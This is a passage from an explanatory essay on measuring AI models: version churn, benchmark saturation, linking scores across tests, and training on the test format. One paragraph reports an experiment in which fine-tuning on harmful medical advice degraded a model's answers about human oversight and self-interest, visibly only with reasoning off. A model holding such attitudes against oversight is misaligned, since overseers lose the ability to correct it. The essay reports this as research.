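| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour, and by mistake on every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful and repetitive, with odd choices of tools |
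| Instruction to write at most 25 words between uses of tools | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic had announced the first change in the product. The second became harmful only because a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning, much as the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 does. The third passed several weeks of internal testing, but the company later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one of them showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

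None of these changes affected the API. Someone who repeated a benchmark through the API in April would have correctly reported that the model's ability had not changed since February, but programmers using the same model in Claude Code were getting worse results. A repeated test meant to show what people get from a product therefore has to be run through that product.

### Which items change between versions

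When a company announces a new version, it usually reports a higher total score. The total does not show churn, which is the share of items that reliably changed in either direction. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measures churn with the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the questionnaire's measurement error. Cacioli treats each benchmark item as a patient, and its results on the old and new versions as the patient's scores before and after therapy.

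The test used 2,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with ten answer options, divided equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every item ten times, with some randomness in its output. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers from the old and new versions, the index for an item is

RCI = (p₂ − p₁) / √(SEM₁² + SEM₂²)

SEM is the standard error of measurement, which Cacioli calculates for each version as

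SEM = SD × √(1 − r)

SD is the standard deviation of p across the items. The reliability r measures how well five of the runs agree with the other five, corrected for using only half the runs. An index above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable deterioration.

For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (8 billion, with its reasoning mode off), the standard errors were 0.045 and 0.031, so the index's denominator is about 0.055. An item that went from three correct answers out of ten to eight out of ten has an index of 0.5/0.055, or about 9.

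| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | Items | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably improved | 306 | 15.3% |
| Reliably worsened | 254 | 12.7% |
| No reliable change | 1,440 | 72.0% |

Churn was therefore 28%, although the total score rose by only 2.8 points, from 44.9% to 47.7%. Most of the unchanged items could not show a change because both versions scored 0% or both scored 100% on them. Among the remaining 652 items, churn was 86%.

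Some of this churn is probably noise, because the index uses one average error for all items. That average is small because items that a model always or never solves add no error. Results are much noisier on an item that both versions solve half the time. Two sets of ten runs on such an item will differ by two or more correct answers about half the time by chance alone, and a difference of two meets the index's threshold for a reliable change.

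The main result holds despite this objection. The median change among the 560 items was 0.9, so about half of them changed by at least nine answers in ten. Chance would almost never produce so large a change. Counting only these items, about 14% of the benchmark still changed, five times the rise in the total score.

Cacioli also shuffled the version labels 1,000 times. The number of improved items, 306, exceeded the 95th percentile of the shuffled results, which was 299, but the number of worsened items, 254, did not. Shuffling the labels can reverse a change but cannot make it smaller, so the test is much like tossing a coin for each of the 560 changed items, which would give more than 299 heads about 5% of the time. The result shows that improvements outnumbered declines by more than chance would usually produce, not that the worsened items were noise. Kaplan's null test, which uses one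 unchanged version in both roles, would be a better check on how many of the changes are real.

The results for a second pair, Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, are harder to use. The total rose by 1.6 points, but the paper reports churn among the items with room to change as 44.7% in one place and 62.1% in another. It also reports that improvements and deteriorations both exceeded the shuffled results, which suggests that the comparison mixed two different counts.

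The losses varied by subject. Qwen 3 improved in three subjects but got worse in law, where about eight items improved for every ten that deteriorated. Llama 3.1 got worse in physics. A law firm that upgraded to Qwen 3 because of its higher total score would have got a model that did slightly worse on legal questions. An item that the old version nearly always failed or nearly always solved could change substantially in only one direction, but this is true in every subject and does not explain why the two families got worse in different ones.

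Most comparisons of versions run each item only once, which is a poor way to identify the items that changed. In the Llama pair, a single run without randomness missed 42% of the items that the index classed as changed, and a quarter of the changes it did show were not reliable. The 42% is probably too high, because the index also counts some noise as change, but a single run still cannot distinguish an unlucky answer from a lost skill. Cacioli estimates that three runs per item would give a reliability of 0.90.

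### Evidence from leading models

These models are small, and Cacioli leaves open whether the largest ones show as much churn. It may not be possible to test this with a saturated benchmark, because few item results can still change. Averages on harder tasks are not enough either, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra could have reached the same average on Epoch AI's staff tasks by doing well on different ones.

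In *Test Before You Deploy*, a small exploratory study, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) compared seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, on individual tasks. They wrote 25 programming prompts with explicit requirements and ran each three to five times. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable from model to model. Output varied more on tasks that required JSON, a strict format for exchanging data. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. A newer model can be better at programming and still break software that expects the old format.

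The study is too small to estimate churn, and some of its comparisons pair a cheap model with an expensive one rather than two successive versions. Chishti and colleagues report that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They take this as a sign of an unannounced change in the service, but ordinary randomness is at least as good an explanation, because on other occasions they saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

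### Changes in conduct

A new version of a model may also treat people differently, whether or not its skills change. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five "trust" benchmarks, which cover truthfulness, social stereotypes, toxic language and whether a model refuses the right requests. With two steps between generations in each family, this gives 40 changes in score.

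Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points, up or down. The researchers estimate that sampling noise alone would have produced an average change of about 2.2 points. Of the 40 changes, 19 (47.5%) were declines. Between Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5, for example, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 51.3% to 24.7%. Fan and colleagues conclude that a trust score applies only to the version tested, and that anyone who relies on it should test each new release.

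That advice is sound, but the size of the changes is less certain. All the models have 12 billion parameters or fewer, and some generations differ in size as well as training. Four of the five benchmarks are non-standard variants, and two of those use answer keys generated by simple rules. Some of the changes may also come from the scoring. One of the three prompt formats asked for reasoning and counted the last answer letter in the output as the answer, but the researchers cut every output off after 64 tokens. A version that had learned to give longer explanations could lose points because it was cut off before reaching its answer.

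These scores measure a model's behaviour more than its skill, so a higher refusal score does not show whether the model has become better at mathematics. The two overlap, however, since Ai2 found that the stereotype benchmark BBQ also depends on reasoning. A change in behaviour can matter as much as a lost skill to a company that has approved a model for its customers, and it can happen while the model's name stays the same. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

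Kaplan's own experiments show that repeating a test in only one setting can miss a change in behavior. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small reasoning model, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model answered questions about self-interest and human oversight much as it would have after training on sound advice alone, even when three quarters of its training examples were harmful. When he switched reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so a model could pass every retest in its default setting but behave differently for customers who use it without reasoning.

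## Whether a score keeps its meaning as models and tests change

Researchers can use the same questions to retest a service or compare successive versions of a model, but this rarely works for models several years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable. The much later o1 and o3 would both score almost perfectly on WinoGrande, the pronoun test. Neither benchmark can measure the full range from GPT-2 to o3, so people who track AI progress have to combine results from different tests.

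A chart of benchmark scores over time shows a trend in ability only if a given score means the same thing throughout. This requirement is called measurement invariance over time. Two models of equal ability, one released in 2022 and the other in 2026, should have the same chance of solving an item.

Several common events change what a score means. Once a benchmark is saturated, models can keep improving without scoring higher. When a new test replaces an old one, scores can jump even though no model has changed, as happened to OpenAI's Codex on the Artificial Analysis coding index. If test items leak into training data, later models solve them more often than equally able earlier models. Developers can also raise scores by training models on the type of question a benchmark uses, such as four-option multiple choice, even if the models never see the actual items.

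### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 text-only benchmarks for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. For each benchmark they took the five best scores on a public leaderboard and compared the gap between the first and the fifth with its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks reached 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as saturated, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This difference is not statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the team analysed many benchmark properties together.

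"Nearly half" is a rough figure because it depends on how the error is calculated. The usual formula divides by the number of items, n. Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise rarely count as saturated. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 87%. With the usual formula, the gap has a standard error of 1.4 points and the index is 0.01, so the benchmark still separates the leaders. Dividing by √n treats the test as if it had only 32 items, which raises the standard error to 8 points and the index to 0.87, and the benchmark counts as saturated. When the team tried the usual formula, the benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same category out of five. The formula also contributes to one of the study's main findings,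 that larger benchmarks are less saturated, because a larger n lowers the index even if the scores stay the same.

Another limitation is that the index measures how close the leading models' scores are to each other, not to the maximum, so five models stuck at 30% would also count as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues call that state stagnation and acknowledge that they often cannot tell it from saturation. They also found that benchmarks with private test sets were no less saturated than those with public ones, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test sets, too few to rule out a benefit from keeping tests private.

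A low score doesn't prove that models have room to improve on a benchmark, either. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists checked the questions, answer keys and grading of six physics benchmarks. Most of the answers they checked that had been marked wrong were marked that way because of faults in the benchmark. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and from 61.0% to 87.2% on a second benchmark. The corrected scores cover only the questions that the physicists kept, so some of the increase may come from dropping questions. Anyone drawing a trend line also has to treat the corrected benchmark as a new test, because comparing an older model's score on the original questions with a newer model's score on the corrected ones would mistake the effect of the corrections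 for progress in the models.

### Whether general ability has split in two

A total score can change its meaning even when the tests stay the same, if those tests stop measuring a common ability. Krakauer argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that this has begun to happen. He collected published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, from February 2019 to December 2025, and applied principal component analysis. This method, which is related to factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores with the largest variance, called the first component. If scores on all the tests rise and fall together, the first component accounts for nearly all the variance.

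More than half of the table was empty, so Krakauer could compare the periods on only four benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (word problems), MATH (competition problems), and HumanEval (coding). Twenty-two models had scores on all four.

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
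| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He thinks models improved in step while every company was enlarging the same kind of network, then grew apart as companies specialised in reasoning, coding or tool use. In the last period he sees signs of a second dimension, which separates models that search at length for an answer from models that recall a lot. If he is right, a single trend line that spans 2024 measures one thing before that year and a mixture of two afterwards.

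Four models are too few to establish this. Krakauer says that the last period is too small to test and that the second dimension is only suggestive. An error in his figures also makes the second dimension look stronger than it is. The eigenvalues of four benchmarks add up to 4, so if the first component has 64% of the variance, the other three share 1.44, yet he reports 1.88 for the second alone. In his simulations with random numbers for seven models, the second eigenvalue exceeded 1.51 one time in twenty, so even 1.44 would not be unusual. The first component's share reached 64% equally often, and chance would produce such a share more often with only four models. The scores from the last period could come from models with two abilities or one, or from no pattern at all.

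A narrower range of scores could produce the same fall without any change in the models' abilities. Suppose that each score is the sum of a common ability and something specific to the test, and that the specific part has a standard deviation of 5 points. If models differ widely in the common ability, with a standard deviation of 15 points, any two tests correlate at

15² / (15² + 5²) = 0.90

For four such tests, the first component's share is (1 + 3 × 0.90)/4, or 92.5%. Suppose the weaker models drop out and the rest are all near the top, so that the common ability varies by only 5 points. The correlation then falls to 25/50 = 0.50 and the share to 62.5%, even though each test still depends on the common ability just as before. The two shares are almost exactly Krakauer's highest and lowest figures for periods with more than three models.

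Scores bunched together over these years. Krakauer notes that a saturated benchmark has too little variance for this type of analysis, and leading models had scored above 90% on several of his benchmarks by the last period. When he pooled all the models, which restores the full range of scores, the first component never explained less than 90% of the variance across the four benchmarks. He thinks the early models in the pool mask a real decline, but the pooled result would look the same if there had been no decline and only the range had shrunk.

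Krakauer puts more weight on the drop between the two middle periods, which is from 92% to 77% when he adds the science questions of GPQA Diamond. But seven models in each period is still a small sample. For a single pair of tests, a correlation of 0.90 among eight models has a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 0.98, and a correlation of 0.73 among seven models has one of zero to 0.96. Krakauer argues that release dates cannot explain the drop, because models within a period are only months apart. However, the earlier of the two periods lasted 13 months, and he estimates that scores on MATH were rising by 34 points a year, which would have pushed that period's correlations up.

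The split remains a reasonable hypothesis, since reasoning models did especially well in mathematics and science. Testing it would require dozens of models from the same few months and benchmarks hard enough to separate their scores. Zhu's July 2026 analysis of 96 configurations comes closest, and it supported a single factor by the rule Zhu had set in advance.

### Linking an old test to a new one

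Testing organisations regularly replace their exams and keep the results comparable by including some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both the old and new versions. This method needs a scale whose units are the same size throughout. Federiakin (2025) explains in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that a percentage is not such a scale, because averaging treats all questions as interchangeable although some are much harder than others. An average can therefore rank models but not show how far apart they are. Item response theory, the family of models behind the equation that Truong and colleagues used to find faulty questions, estimates ability and difficulty in the same units.

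In that equation, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equals the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. Suppose an old model took the 2023 test, a new model took the 2026 test, and both tests contain the same 50 anchor items of equal difficulty. The old model solves 50% of the anchors and the new one solves 73%. Since ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1, the new model's ability is one unit higher. If the new model solves half of the remaining items on the 2026 test, those items are one unit harder than the anchors. The old model, which never saw them, should solve about 27%.

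The calculation depends on the anchors keeping the same difficulty. Suppose the two models are equally able, and the new one solves 73% of the anchors only because some were in its training data. The calculation would still put the new model one unit ahead, and it would rate all the other items on the 2026 test one unit too hard. Psychologists therefore check anchors for differential item functioning between the two dates and drop any that have become unusually easy. This check matters more for language models than for people, because models can memorise a published item exactly and because many items change from solved to unsolved between versions even when the total score hardly changes. Keeping the anchors secret helps, but testing a model through a company's service reveals them to the company.

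### One scale for 38 benchmarks

Public benchmarks were not designed with anchors, but many models have taken several of them. Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, use these models as the links. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with fewer than four scores, and fitted the equation

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

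C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The data don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, so Ho and colleagues set D to 0 and α to 1 for WinoGrande. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with a different scale.

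The next table uses four of their capability estimates. The third column gives the scores the equation predicts on WinoGrande, and the last column gives the scores it predicts on an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4.

| Model | Capability | WinoGrande | Invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 85% | 29% |
| o1 (high reasoning) | 2.28 | 91% | 75% |
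| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 2.65 | 93% | 93% |

GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4 on the joint scale, although the gain looks small on WinoGrande and enormous on the invented benchmark. The leading models' capabilities rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). When Ho and colleagues refitted the scale 100 times with random selections of benchmarks, the rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 95% of the time, so it doesn't depend on one or two popular tests.

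The equation assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is plainly untrue. Claude models did better than it predicts on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that includes images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The predictions were still good for most benchmarks with plenty of data. The assumption is riskier for long trends than for comparisons within a year, because early models are connected to recent ones only through a chain of intermediate models and tests. The early tests cover everyday common sense, while the recent ones cover research mathematics and software. If these require different abilities, a one-unit rise in 2021 reflects a different kind of improvement from a one-unit rise in 2025.

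The method also takes measurement invariance for granted. Each benchmark has one difficulty for all models, old and new. If a benchmark gets easier for newer models because of leaks or practice, the equation can only record the change as greater capability. Ho and colleagues looked for this by comparing benchmarks from 2024 onwards that a leading developer had reported at least once with benchmarks that none had. Models came out 0.12 units more capable on the first group, or about two and a half months of progress at the average rate, and random groupings often gave gaps of that size. The result argues against heavy tuning to particular famous benchmarks. It cannot rule out training that raises scores on both groups at once, such as practice with common question formats. (Google DeepMind, whose models are among those tested, paid for the study.)

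Claims that progress is speeding up depend even more on the scale, because they compare distances at different points along it. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress roughly doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. When they ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time, so they recommend using it only to flag changes to examine further.

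### Giving old and new models the same preparation

No analysis of published scores can separate a model's ability from its practice with a type of question, so an experiment is needed. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) ran one in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They divided 56 base models, which have had no instruction training, into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. From about that date, developers start to report practices such as mixing question-and-answer data into the main training text. This is not contamination, since it involves no test items, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard it as cheating.

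They first estimated how much better the newer models were for the same amount of computation in training:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the computation, c is the point at which a model starts to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead. The researchers then trained every model further on the same practice material and measured the lead again. The material was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. As a check, they also trained copies of the older models on this material and compared them with the originals.

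| Comparison at equal computation | Lead on MMLU (points) | Lead on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer over older models, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same models after equal preparation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same models after equal preparation | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Practice alone gave the older models about the same advantage that the newer ones had, and both advantages disappeared when the models were equally prepared. Another experiment makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation. HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles) are usually scored by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead when scored this way, but they had a large lead when the researchers listed the same answers as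 options A to D. The questions were the same, so the newer models must have been better at multiple choice.

The result applies to models with equal computation, but newer models usually had more, so they were still better overall. For GSM8K, the preparation included 600,000 mathematics problems, which probably taught the models some mathematics as well as the format. If newer models had already learned that mathematics, their lead was partly a real difference in ability, which the experiment removed. The HellaSwag and ARC Challenge results are stronger evidence that familiarity with a format can look like progress. All the models had 70 billion parameters or fewer and date from 2024 or before, so the size of the effect in current leading models is unknown.

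### Whether rankings hold up better than scores

Moritz Hardt, one of the three researchers behind that experiment, published a book on benchmarks in 2026. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. He argues that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when nobody should take the scores at face value.

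An error that shifts every model's score equally doesn't change the differences between models. If model A should score 60% and model B 55%, but faulty questions lower both scores by ten points, A still leads by five. When researchers rebuilt two image benchmarks, and when they corrected Humanity's Last Exam, scores changed but the ranking of models hardly did.

However, the ranking is reliable only if the distortion affects all models about equally. Practice with the test format affects models unequally, and it would put B ahead if only B's developer had provided it. Leaked test questions do too, and only some model families did worse on the new problems written to match GSM8K. The choice of harness reversed the order of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. Hardt's own work with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner is evidence that a ranking of old and new models can reflect how they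 were prepared for the test.

Their remedy is to prepare all the models equally before testing, and some evidence suggests that this makes rankings more dependable. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models ranked differently on GSM8K and on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, when tested as released. The two rankings agreed much better after a short round of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward that in this case needed no prepared training examples. Where two benchmarks already agreed, the preparation did not change the order. But testers must be able to train each model, which is difficult without its weights. The rankings after preparation also reflect each model's potential for a task rather than its performance as released. A customer who uses the model as released may be better off with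 one that performs well without preparation.

Some rankings disagree for a reason unrelated to preparation, which is that models have different strengths. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) examines rankings based on head-to-head comparisons of models' answers. It finds that one model tends to beat another much more decisively within a single language and type of task than in random samples of the comparisons. A model that is clearly better at creative writing in Portuguese can be clearly worse at technical questions in Turkish, and a global ranking averages such differences away. The paper proposes a small set of rankings instead of one. Similarly, two models with nearly the same index finished 17 points apart on Epoch AI's staff tasks.

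Rankings are also least reliable for the top models, which are the ones people most want to rank. By Akhtar and colleagues' measure, nearly half of the benchmarks could not reliably separate the five leading models. On a saturated test, a few faulty questions can decide the order, as they did for DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K. Hardt's case is therefore strongest for models that are far apart, had similar preparation, and are compared on the kind of task they are meant for.

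Even a correct ranking shows only part of a trend. If each year's best model beats the previous year's on a fair test, models are getting better at that task. But the ranking can't show whether they improved more in 2026 than in 2025, because it leaves out the size of each improvement. It also can't show whether any model is good enough for the job, since even the best one may make too many mistakes.
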